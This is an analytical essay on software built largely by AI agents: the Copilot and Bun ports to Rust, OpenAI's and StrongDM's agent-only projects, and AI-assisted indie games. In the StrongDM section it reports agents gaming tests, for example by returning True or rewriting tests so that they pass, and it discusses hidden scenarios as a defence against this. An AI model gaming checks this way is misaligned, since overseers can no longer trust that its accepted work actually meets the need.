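Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, led the work. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports that, by Toub's account, the rewrite took around $120,000 in AI use and about three weeks of his own time, and that he estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

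GitHub's team replaced one component per pull request, in the main version of the code, and used the N-API interface to let the remaining TypeScript and the new Rust call each other. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, and Engineer's Codex reports 135 releases along the way. A typical release therefore contained about one newly translated component, so the team had few places to look if something broke.

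Danjou, who moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, prefers this approach because the tool was always fit to release. He calls merging a million lines in one go "merging hope". Sumner's objection to temporary connecting code is also reasonable, and agents weaken the old argument that translating everything together can ruin a product by stopping new features for a year. A pause of 11 days probably won't do that, but 11 days was only the time Bun took to reach the merge. The stable release came about fifteen and a half weeks after the port began, which is slightly longer than GitHub's whole migration took, although Bun 1.4 also contained other changes.

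GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. The $120,000 and three weeks don't include their time, so the full cost was higher. The year or two also overstates what the team gained, because nobody would have done the work by hand, as with METR's 20-hour tasks.

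In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster when another program loaded it directly. In early October, direct loading was still optional, so the team could watch how it performed for volunteers before making it the default.

### What reading every line would take

A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days, to read the 535,000 lines of Bun's Zig version. The Rust version, at about 780,000 lines, would take 244 days, not counting any time spent reading the Zig alongside it.

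The table shows how many people would have to read full time, eight hours a day, to finish by the end of each port.

| Port | Lines of Rust | Reading time | Time the port took | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | 25,000 | 63 hours | 2 weeks | 1 |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 2,000 hours | 14.5 weeks | 4 |
| Bun | 780,000 | 1,950 hours | 11 days | 23 |

Reading all the code would still have left two-thirds of the saving on Bun, since it would have taken 244 working days and three engineers working for a year is about 750. But it would have ruined the schedule unless Sumner could find 23 available people who knew both languages. It also wouldn't have caught everything. When Oertel and colleagues planted faults in short programs, readers missed a third of those in code they hadn't seen before.

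Neither team tried to read all the code. Jovanović says that no human read all 800,000 lines of the Copilot runtime. If Toub had spent his entire three weeks reading, he would have covered 48,000 lines, or 6%. Sumner read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original Zig code, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences and enforcing the porting guide.

A random sample can show how reliable the rest of the code is likely to be. If a careful reviewer reads the translations of 300 random files and finds no serious fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of files contain one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Bun's Zig files averaged 370 lines, and reading 300 translations of about that length takes about 35 working days. But 1% of the 1,448 files is still about 14, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer never misses a serious fault.

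Sampling is more useful for finding recurring mistakes. A reviewer who finds one mistranslated pattern can have agents search the whole program for it and correct the porting guide. To find a fault that occurs only once, a team needs to run the program.

### What broke in Bun

By July, Sumner had counted 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and failed in the new one. His team had fixed them all. The full test suite had passed before the merge, so each of these faults had got past it. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One, in simplified form, was this Zig line:

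```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
```

The agents translated it as:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line runs in every version of the program, but in Rust, everything inside `debug_assert!` disappears from the version that users receive, so that version of Bun stopped adding the file. In some projects this broke hot reloading, which updates a web page while a developer edits its code. Bun's debugging version still worked. A team could catch this kind of fault by testing the version it ships.

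Another fault made the new version of Bun crash when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes, whereas the old version ignored the leftover byte. No test covered this case, but feeding the same random files to both versions would probably have exposed it quickly.

The third example is harder to catch by comparing small inputs. An agent had set a storage size to 64 as a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase would fill in the real one. The Zig version had used up to 2,048. Nobody replaced the temporary value, and the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Small test projects never came near the limit, but some real ones did. Only trying Bun on large projects, as users can with an early release, is likely to reveal a fault like this. Two AI reviewers had checked every line before it was committed, but they reviewed one change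 at a time, and the temporary value may have looked acceptable when the agent wrote it.

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, raises the most important objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asking why anyone should trust the test suite with a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. The 19 regressions show that the suite wasn't sufficient. But in the port it only had to detect changes from behaviour that users already relied on. Sumner was counting on Rust's compiler to prevent many of the memory faults that tests had missed.

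That protection has gaps, because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler allows operations whose safety it can't check. *2026 W20* (2026), a summary of Bun's changes around the time of the merge, lists a serious fault of this general kind in one of Bun's data structures. The same work had added Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for such faults. After the merge, the team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began sending random inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people reviewed.

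Sumner also replies that the new version is better. He says version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. When he built the same small project 2,000 times in one process, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. These results favour the port, but one serious regression could matter more than 128 minor bugs, and some regressions may not have been noticed yet.

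Kelley also argues that some of the gains, such as a smaller program file, had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's own figures partly support this. The Linux file shrank by 18 MB, of which he attributes only 6.8 MB to the initial rewrite. Sumner also says Bun was already testing its Zig code with random inputs, while Kelley says the team had told him it wasn't. Both have a stake in the argument, since Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation and Sumner's employer sells the model that did the port.

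AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Sumner by citing the guide, the trial run and the reviews as evidence that he did far more than type one prompt and accept the result. This answers the charge of carelessness but not Kelley's question about the tests.

### Code that nobody on the team wrote

A team also has to maintain the code it merges. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, and that anyone who understands the Zig will understand the translated Rust. He shows a function in both languages, and the two versions match almost line for line. His argument is strong for Bun because the agents kept the original structure. It would be weaker for a port that reorganised the program or moved it to a language the team couldn't read.

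The Rust code still needs work because it stays close to the Zig. In a forum thread about Kelley's post, also called *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one commenter objects that the quoted cost doesn't cover a finished rewrite, because the code isn't yet written the way Rust programmers would write it. Sumner agrees that this work remains and planned to do it gradually after version 1.4. Each change should make the code safer or easier for Rust programmers to work with, but will also make it look less like the program his team remembers.

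The old program also becomes less useful as a standard for testing. When the team adds a feature the Zig version never had, they have nothing to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the feature should do and write tests for it.

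## New products with no handwritten code: OpenAI and StrongDM

Unlike a team rewriting an existing program, a team building a new product has no old version to test against, so it has to decide what the product should do and find another way to check that it does. In the summer of 2025, small teams at OpenAI and at StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software, each began building new software under the rule that people would write none of the code. OpenAI's engineers could still read the code, but StrongDM's rules prohibited people from reading it.

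Nearly everything known about the two projects comes from the people who ran them, and both companies had an interest in making the projects look good. OpenAI sells Codex, the agent its team used. StrongDM had agreed to a takeover the month before it published its account, as a team member mentioned on Hacker News, a discussion site.

### A million lines in five months

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes OpenAI's project, which started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven by the time Lopopolo wrote about the project in February. The product was still an internal beta, with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside. Lopopolo doesn't name the product, but in a later interview, Latent Space's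 *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, describes it as a desktop app with a cloud backend.

These figures are consistent with one another. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests take about 430 engineer-days. Five months contain about 108 weekdays, so the team would have averaged about four people, which is plausible for one that grew from three to seven.

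The claimed saving is harder to check because nobody built the product by hand for comparison. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. By that estimate, building it by hand would have taken 4,300 engineer-days, or about 17 years of one person's work. In the interview, Lopopolo says the first month and a half went ten times slower than working by hand. For the whole five months to average ten times faster, the remaining 15 weeks or so must have averaged about 14 times faster.

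The line count isn't conclusive, because it includes documentation and internal tools, and agents may use more lines than people would for the same features. For example, the team sometimes had Codex write its own version of a small public library so that agents could read and change all of it. This added lines that a team working by hand would have imported.

### Specifications and a map for the agent

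Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed to work towards broad goals. When it failed at a task, the engineers broke the task into smaller pieces and had Codex build those. They also identified the missing tool or information and had Codex add it to the repository.

Engineers start a task by describing it in a prompt. They also turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria, which state what the finished change must do. A small change gets a temporary plan. For complex work, the team stores an "execution plan" with the code. This plan includes a log of progress and decisions, so a new agent session can continue the work without anyone explaining it again.

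The team first put all its standing instructions in one large file. The file took up space in the model's limited input, went out of date, and made everything look equally important. The engineers replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of product specifications, design documents, plans, known problems and quality grades for each part of the app. If the team settles a question in a chat, someone has to add the answer to this folder, because Codex can't otherwise see it.

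Automatic checks confirm that the documents are current and link to one another, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. In terms of the cost rule, the team writes much of the brief (b) once and reuses it for every later task. This saves the most on a long project and is probably not worth the trouble for a program that needs five changes.

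### Design rules that a program enforces

Written advice wasn't enough to keep the code consistent, so the team turned many of its rules into linters, programs that check code automatically. One rule divides each area of the app into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allows dependencies between them in only one direction. Others cover the names of data types, the format of log messages and the maximum size of a file. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the fault.

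Suppose the password reset site had a similar rule, and an agent made the reset page read the token table directly, bypassing the code that checks whether a link has expired. The page would still work for new links, but the linter would reject the change with an error message naming the function to call instead.

The team also adds rules after faults. In the interview, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network call with no timeout (a limit on how long the program waits for an answer). An engineer can ask Codex to add the timeout and update the reliability guide to require one on every network call. A linter could then check that each call has a timeout, but it couldn't easily determine whether a limit such as 30 seconds is sensible for that call.

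### Letting agents use the app

As Codex produced more changes, the engineers no longer had time to test them all. So they let each agent start its own copy of the app, click through it, take screenshots, and read its logs and performance data. An engineer can now ask an agent to make the app start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can measure the startup time, edit the code, and measure again. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

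Codex can reproduce a bug, record a video of the failure, fix the code, and record a second video of the app working. It then opens a pull request, responds to comments, repairs any failed build and merges the change. It is supposed to involve a person only when the task needs human judgement.

The videos let a person review the software's behaviour instead of its code. On the password reset site, someone could spend a few seconds watching a link fail for `ana+shop@example.com` and then work after the fix. But the video shows only the case the agent recorded, so it wouldn't reveal that the new code had stopped working for some other address, or that an attacker could now forge a link.

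### Cleaning up poor code

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so poor code spreads. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as output grew.

They then wrote down a set of "golden principles". One is to use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Enforcing it would have caught the agent that ignored the reset site's existing encoding function. Background agents regularly search for code that breaks the principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests to fix it. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

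This is a sensible way to deal with faults that someone has already recognised. It is less clear whether it keeps the whole code base healthy, because Lopopolo gives no figures for defects or complexity over time, and agents assign the quality grades. Complexity figures would be useful here because projects that adopted Cursor showed a lasting rise in complexity within months. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the design of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years.

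### Where OpenAI's engineers still reviewed

At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 2,500 hours, or about 310 working days. That is nearly three-quarters of the team's 430 engineer-days, not counting any code that Codex wrote and later replaced.

Human review of a pull request is optional before it merges. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to do the same, and revises the change until they approve it. In early versions, the agent that wrote the code acted on every comment, and it and the reviewer sometimes never reached agreement. The team then allowed the writing agent to postpone or reject comments, and told the reviewing agents to favour merging. This keeps work moving, but it also means that AI review screens for serious faults instead of examining the code closely.

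By April 2026, most human code review happened after the merge. Lopopolo compares it to leading an organisation of 500 engineers, where the leader reads a sample to find out what teams are struggling with. A person still decides when to prepare a release and must approve a smoke test (a quick run through the app's main functions) before users get the new version. Latent Space's headline figure of "0% human review" therefore refers to code review before merging, which people could still do if they chose.

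The smoke test suits this product because the team releases a desktop app in versions, so someone may still catch a fault after the merge but before the release. On a website that publishes every merged change immediately, reading code after the merge would be too late to catch faults before release. Lopopolo also agreed with the interviewers that the app doesn't need the reliability of infrastructure, and warned against assuming that the method works for existing code bases.

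### StrongDM's two rules

StrongDM's team set stricter rules for software with more at stake. McCarthy, then the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two other people on 14 July 2025 (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Its rules forbid people to write or review code, which puts it at Shapiro's level 5. People's only job is to define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter.

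The independent programmer Simon Willison saw a demonstration by invitation that October. He reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026) that the software managed people's permissions across several connected services. A fault in it could give someone access to files they should not see, and Willison calls security software the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

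StrongDM's *Techniques* compares code to the weights of a machine-learning model, the millions of numbers that determine its output. Engineers judge a model by giving it inputs and examining its outputs, not by reading its weights, and StrongDM treats its code the same way. The comparison is only partly convincing. People don't read weights because they mostly can't understand them, but a programmer who reads code can find a fault that no test has triggered.

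### Scenarios that the agents can't rewrite

The team's first attempts didn't get far without tests. Once it added them, the agents began taking shortcuts. On the password reset site, a shortcut might look like this:

```python
def link_is_valid(link):
    return True
```

A test that requests a link and opens it straight away would pass. A test that opens an expired link would fail, but an agent that can edit the test suite could change that test to match the code.

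McCarthy's team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base. One for the reset site might read: "Ana requests a link and opens it the next day. The site rejects the link and offers to send a new one." An agent that can't see the scenario can't delete it or write code just to pass it. The idea comes from machine learning, where engineers hold back some of their data to test whether a model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples.

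A language model judges each run through a scenario, because the right outcome can take many forms. The page might say "this link has expired" or "please request a new link", and a test that looks for exact words would reject one of them. Much of StrongDM's software also contains AI agents of its own, which can behave differently each time. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction:

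satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model approves 980 of the 1,000 runs, for a satisfaction of 98%. The 20 failures might be spread over many scenarios, so a user would occasionally have to try again. Or they might all come from one scenario, in which the site accepts an expired link every time. Both cases have the same average, but only the first version might be fit to release. A team using this measure needs to check each scenario separately, and for security it should probably require that some scenarios never fail.

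### Copies of Slack and Okta

StrongDM's software has to work with outside services such as Okta, which manages employees' logins, and the chat service Slack. Testing against the real services would be slow, since they limit requests and may block an account that behaves like an attacker. So the team had agents build the Digital Twin Universe, a set of working imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets.

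According to Willison, an agent received a service's public documentation and built a program that responds to requests as the service does. To test this copy, the team required popular software libraries written for the real service to work with it too. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. Agents playing employees can then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real system.

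Comparing the copy with the live service is essential because the agent that builds the copy and the agent that builds the product may misunderstand the documentation in the same way. The product would then work with the copy and fail with the real service. A copy can also behave more simply than the real service. For example, the real service might take a minute to withdraw someone's access, while the copy does so at once. A program that reports "access removed" immediately would pass every simulated scenario but still leave a former employee a minute to download files.

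### A thousand dollars a day

McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI tokens for each engineer has room to improve its factory. This is a target, and McCarthy doesn't report what the team spent. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and says the methods interest him much less at that price.

If an engineer also costs the employer $1,000 a day, spending at this rate doubles the cost, so the factory has to more than double the useful output to pay for itself. Much of the money goes to checking. When Willison first described the team, without naming it, he said that a huge amount of the agents' work went into tests, tools, simulations and demonstrations. In the cost rule, the team is paying to replace v, the minutes people would spend on review.

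OpenAI's method isn't cheap either. Lopopolo has called it borderline negligent to use fewer than a billion tokens a day. Latent Space puts the price of that many tokens at roughly $2,000 to $3,000, and OpenAI's staff have no usage limits. So even if the tenfold saving in time is correct, it would not cut costs tenfold.

### Passing the checks without meeting the need

Willison asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. An agent that misunderstands the request may build the wrong thing and then write tests that confirm it. StrongDM keeps its scenarios away from the agents that write the code and runs them in conditions close to real use. This works well against agents that pass tests by writing `return True` or by rewriting the tests. It helps less with misunderstandings if AI also drafts the scenarios. McCarthy's post shows a tool for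 curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that AI drafts at least some of them.

Repeated testing weakens the protection further. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that feeds some of the output back to the agents and runs until the held-back scenarios pass and keep passing. In machine learning, a model's score on held-back data is no longer an independent test once engineers have repeatedly adjusted the model in response to it. Similarly, an agent may learn from repeated failures how to satisfy a scenario without ever seeing its text.

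Even without such learning, a loop that stops at the first success selects for faulty work that happens to pass. Let a be the share of attempts that really meet the need, and f the share of faulty attempts that pass anyway. If good attempts always pass and each attempt is independent, the share of accepted work that is faulty is

(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

Suppose the scenarios let through only 5% of faulty attempts, so f = 0.05. On an easy task, where half of all attempts meet the need, about 5% of the accepted work is faulty. On a hard task, where only one attempt in twenty meets the need, 49% is faulty, even though the checks are equally strict. A factory therefore needs its best scenarios for the tasks on which its agents fail most often, and a long series of failed attempts is a good reason for a person to review the one that finally passed.

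Some requirements never become scenarios. One programmer on Hacker News described an agent that had to delete an entry from a hash map. A hash map can find an entry almost at once, but the agent searched through every entry. The tests passed, but the program would slow down as the data grew. Another commenter replied that the specification should include a time limit, and that nobody would then need to see the code. A third objected that two operations can each meet their limits and still interfere when a user runs one straight after the other. A time limit is a good answer for problems that someone foresees, but a programmer reading the code might notice a slow search that nobody had foreseen.

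### What outsiders found in the released code

StrongDM released some of its software, so outsiders can check a little of this. CXDB, a system for storing agents' conversations, has about 32,000 lines of code. A programmer on Hacker News who knew Rust spent a few minutes looking through a few files and listed several likely faults, but was not certain that any was a bug.

The most worrying problem was that the code often ignored errors. Rust has a function called `unwrap_or_default` that returns an empty or zero value when an operation fails. It is sometimes the right choice, but in a storage system it could make a conversation that the program failed to read look empty. A scenario would reveal this only if it made the read fail. Another reader found that the instructions referred to a ready-made package that didn't exist.

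A team member thanked the programmer and promised to set agents to work on the list. He or she added that the team had decided to release CXDB only days before, and that human experts could still generally beat the models. The programmer hadn't seen StrongDM's security product, so this is weak evidence about it. But it suggests that code can pass the team's checks and still contain things a competent reader would question within minutes.

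The team also released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, as a specification with no code. One reader counted 6,000 to 7,000 lines of instructions, gave them to Claude and got a working agent. The agent built a toy weather app that the reader thought was better than those Claude had built alone. But a specification that long takes considerable work to write and review.

### Evidence that would settle the question

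To test held-back scenarios directly, researchers could have agents build each feature in a set twice, once with only the tests the agents write themselves and once with scenarios they can't see. Outside testers would then count the serious faults in each version, using scenarios that neither the agents nor the team had seen. If the versions built with held-back scenarios had far fewer faults, the method would deserve much of the credit StrongDM gives it.

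Planting faults would take less work. A team could break the code in 200 known ways, such as removing an expiry check or giving a user one permission too many, and count how many the scenarios catch. It could also run a sample of scenarios against the real Slack and Okta and report how often the results differ from those with the copies. Over a longer period, the most important measure would be the number of faults users find after release, preferably compared with the number for a similar product whose code people review.

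McCarthy and Lopopolo report none of these figures. McCarthy doesn't give a satisfaction score either, and one would mean little without the scenarios used to measure it. Willison's account is useful because he doesn't work for StrongDM. He found the demonstration convincing, but a demonstration can't show how often software fails in daily use.

### Light and dark factories

In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) calls a software factory dark if it ships code that no person has read. In a light factory, agents still do most of the building, but people judge the product and its design before the agents start, and a person reads the result before release. Reading a 200-line plan can save a reviewer from working out the same decision from 2,000 lines of code.

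The two companies fall at different points between these.

| | OpenAI | StrongDM |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to build | Engineers, partly from users' feedback | People, through specifications, scenarios and constraints |
| Who writes the code | Codex | Agents |
| Who reads it before it merges | Agents, and people if they wish | No person |
| Who checks its behaviour | Agents operate the app, and a person approves a smoke test before release | Models judge the runs through scenarios |
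| Who rebuilds | Agents, through small clean-ups or new attempts | Agents, until the scenarios pass |

Reviewing code, behaviour and specifications can catch different faults. For example, the reset feature that copies the site's address from the visitor's request lets an attacker forge the link. Someone reviewing the code could notice where the address comes from. Someone reviewing only behaviour would have to think of sending a forged request, because the feature works for every honest visitor. Someone reviewing only the specification could add the rule "always use the site's own address", but would then rely on the agents to follow it and on a scenario to check that they had.

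Reviewing how software behaves also reveals little about how hard its code will be to change. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* quotes a research argument that a design's quality depends on requirements nobody knows yet. Two versions of the reset site might behave identically today, but adding support for text messages might take a day's work in one and a month's in the other.

Osmani would decide separately for each kind of task whether agents can work without human oversight. He would allow it where the check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, as with a nightly job that fixes one kind of style violation and opens a single short pull request. He would keep people overseeing login systems, billing and anything else where a mistake would be serious and only a person would notice it. By that rule, StrongDM chose one of the worst products for a dark factory, unless its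 scenarios are far better than ordinary tests.

Osmani's main evidence comes from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, who ran a factory for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. This is a single case, and Osmani doesn't say whether Horthy had anything like StrongDM's held-back scenarios or OpenAI's clean-up agents. It is still a reason to be careful with the early successes StrongDM and OpenAI reported, since both companies published their accounts within seven months of starting.

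### After February 2026

Engineers on OpenAI's team went from 3.5 pull requests each per day at the end of December to between five and ten in January, after they began using GPT-5.2. Lopopolo found it exhausting to switch between so many agents. OpenAI reports that most of its engineers could manage only three to five agent sessions at once before their productivity fell.

The company's answer was Symphony, a program that assigns an agent to every open task in a team's task tracker and leaves people to review the results. If an engineer rejects a result, Symphony deletes the attempt and starts again, ideally after the engineer has worked out what the agent was missing. Some teams merged six times as many pull requests (a 500% increase) in their first three weeks with it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. OpenAI gives this figure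 only for "some" teams and only for those three weeks, and the extra changes may be less valuable than the old ones. Help Net Security notes that each change seems to take less effort when no engineer has to supervise it, so teams probably try things they would once have skipped.

People also understand less of the code they own. Lopopolo admits he often lost track of its state, and once did not know that a colleague's agent had replaced the tool Codex used to operate the app. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to keep everyone informed. With seven engineers, that takes more than five hours of working time a day, which should count as a drawback of not reading the code.

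The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to a speaker profile on the event site Sched. The purchase and the new company show that people with money take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that the software has few faults.

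It is also unclear who answers for a fault in code that nobody read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a partial answer together with Delinea. Before a software factory releases a new version, a named person has to approve it with a key, which leaves a record of who did so. This is action approval rather than code review. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screen, and someone approving a release from a dark factory has much less information to judge by.

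## Making a game with AI: Panzer Island and studies of independent developers

Besides working code, a game needs art, sound, often a story, and balance, which means setting the strengths of characters, enemies and rewards so that the game is neither too easy nor too hard. A developer who hands all the code to agents still needs somebody to play the game, because a test suite can check that a hit removes 12 points of an enemy's health but not whether the fight is enjoyable.

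### Panzer Island's design documents

Panzer Island is a strategy game in which enemy drones react as the player's characters move. One developer made it without a testing team. In *How generative AI supported the making of Panzer Island*, a June 2026 account, the developer describes the division of work as "AI generates candidates; I make decisions." Claude and two other coding tools helped with the programming, and Google's Gemini generated the character portraits.

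Before writing any code, the developer wrote a design document with all the rules, a story document covering six chapters, and guides to balance, visual style and dialogue. An AI then reviewed these documents. A rule such as "drones react when you move" led to questions about what counts as a reaction and what happens when several drones react to the same step. The developer had to settle these before anyone could program the rule, and the rules for enemy fire took several rounds. The AI also found gaps in the story's timeline. This is delegation at the advice level, since the AI raised problems and the developer resolved them. Documents this detailed take a long time to write, but few questions about the rules came up later.

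The balance document deals with a problem in long strategy games, where characters' stats grow until the original design no longer works. In Panzer Island, the characters' attack and the drones' health grow by one shared factor, and the drones' attack and the characters' defence and health grow by another. Suppose a character deals 20 damage and a drone has 60 health, so destroying it takes three hits. If both numbers grow by half, to 30 and 90, it still takes three. The formula preserves the ratio but doesn't show whether three hits is the right number, so if three is tedious in the first chapter, it will be just as tedious in the sixth.

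### A solver and an AI playtester

With a lot of help from AI, the developer built four tools in Python. One is an editor for placing terrain, drones and objectives on a stage. Another is for writing cutscenes, the story scenes around the fights, and a third sets how quickly characters and drones grow stronger. The fourth, a solver, plays each stage by itself to check whether it can be won.

The solver contains a second copy of the game's rules, so it can play without starting the game. At each step it works down a ranked list of moves that starts with a valuable kill with a special attack, then a kill with no downside, then a move that lures an enemy. It plays the ten stages of the first chapter in about a minute. When it wins, it saves its moves, and the game can replay them on screen.

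A win is strong evidence that a stage can be cleared, especially once the real game has replayed it, but a failure is weaker evidence because a solver that always takes the highest-ranked move may miss a plan that gives up a kill now to win later. The developer treats a stage that the solver can't clear within its time limit as almost certainly too hard, which is a sensible rule of thumb. The two copies of the rules must stay identical, or the solver will find wins that don't work in the game. The developer therefore updates both together, and more than 200 tests check the solver's copy after each change. The game itself has over 400 tests.

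Next, an AI agent plays the stage as text. It receives the rules, the story so far, the characters' current levels and skills, the stage files and the solver's moves. It goes through the cutscenes and the fight in order, then reports on the rules, the story and the stage as a whole. For example, it can check whether a tactic taught in the tutorial works, such as firing at a group of artillery. It may correct text and logic without asking, but the developer must approve any change to enemies, maps, character strengths or the structure of a stage.

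Unlike a new player, this agent has read the list of enemies and often a winning sequence of moves, so it is a poor judge of whether a beginner would get lost or be surprised by an ambush.

### Which work the developer delegated

The table matches the work to the five working levels. The matches for images are loose, because the levels describe code.

| Work | What AI did | What the developer did | Closest level |
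|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, story and dialogue | Reviewed drafts and flagged inconsistencies | Wrote them and made the decisions | Advice |
| Sprites (the small figures on the map) and sound effects | Helped draft the programs that produce them | Refined the programs | Writing together |
| Editors, solver and changes to data formats | Did much of the coding | Reviewed every change and ran the tests | Role reversal |
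| 196 character portraits | Generated the images | Wrote and revised the prompts | Role reversal |
| Corrections after the AI playtest | Found and fixed faults in text and logic | Confirmed the changes | Role reversal |
| Final balance, pacing and fun | Supplied evidence | Played the game and decided | Not delegated |

The developer lists sprites and sound effects among the things made without AI, but also notes that AI helped draft the code behind them. No AI model produced the images or sounds themselves. A program draws the same sprite every time, so the developer could change a character's colours by editing two values. Gemini's portraits were harder to control, and details such as skin tone varied between expressions until the prompts specified them. A human composer wrote the music.

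The developer estimates that AI saved several weeks on the tools, though METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be wrong. The developer sometimes merged code they understood only in outline. Tests caught most of the resulting faults, but a few got through and took careful debugging. The portraits needed so many revisions that the developer doubts AI is faster than hiring an artist for anyone who cares about the details.

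### Clearable stages and enjoyable ones

Suppose a stage sends ten drones down a corridor, one at a time. The player's character starts with 100 health, loses five to each drone and destroys each one with a single shot. The solver clears the stage with 50 health left, but a player would have pressed the same button ten times. In a second version, the drones arrive by two routes and the player can block only one, so they have to choose. The solver clears this version too, and its result for both is just "cleared", which doesn't show that only the second gives the player a real choice.

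The developer could have the solver count how many kinds of move it used, or measure how close it came to losing. These numbers would help flag dull stages, but they don't show whether a stage is fun, since a narrow escape may thrill one player and infuriate another. The Panzer Island account says the solver "finds clearable paths; it does not find enjoyable ones". The developer made the final judgement by playing the game repeatedly on real hardware.

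That judgement sets a minimum for the checking time (v in the cost rule). If each stage takes 20 minutes to play, replaying the first chapter after a change to the characters' strengths takes more than three hours, however quickly an agent made the change. The solver and the AI playtester save time by catching broken stages before anyone plays them. A developer who has played a stage fifty times is a poor judge of how it feels to a newcomer, so it helps to let other people try the game early.

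### Slotbound and other games built with AI

In Slotbound, players pull a slot machine's lever to summon fighters and build an army. Its developer, who works alone as Optima Arch, released a public demo four months before the game's release. PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик без опыта в геймдеве создал на ИИ успешный азартный рогалик Slotbound* dates the demo to 10 July 2026, after about eight months of work, and reports that the developer had no experience of making games. AI tools therefore probably wrote most of the code. According to Berlik (2026), in *Stworzył swoją pierwszą grę z pomocą AI i osiągnął ogromny sukces*, they helped mainly with programming, but also with visuals and promotion. The developer designed the mechanics, tested and balanced the game, fixed bugs and checked everything the AI produced.

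Slotbound went on sale on the PC game store Steam on 13 November. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports that it sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and 91% of its user reviews were positive. The developer spent the first week fixing bugs and releasing updates, so testing had missed some faults.

This reception is good evidence that people enjoy Slotbound, but little evidence of the quality of its code. The trade site GameBusiness.jp (2026) credits the game's appeal to the trial and error of building an army. Two copies of the same fighter can have different traits, so players must decide which to keep. The developer didn't delegate these design choices. Slotbound is also well known because it sold so well. *Shame on Developers Who Use It* (McFerran, 2026) reports that almost half of the games released on Steam in October used generative AI.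 Very few games of any kind sell 200,000 copies in a week.

A developer can keep the creative decisions and still not finish the game. *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game* describes a failed project with a similar division of labour, in which a person with some programming experience supplied the vision and tested the game while AI did all the coding. The developer later decided to continue only if, within about a month, they could hand-write the game's finite-state machine, which typically controls whether a character is standing, jumping or attacking. The kind of game may affect the outcome. AI Game Changers' *AI was my engineering team, not my creative director* interviews an accountant who had never programmed but published Curve Clash, a multiplayer game, in under seven months, and discusses why simple mechanics suit this way of working.

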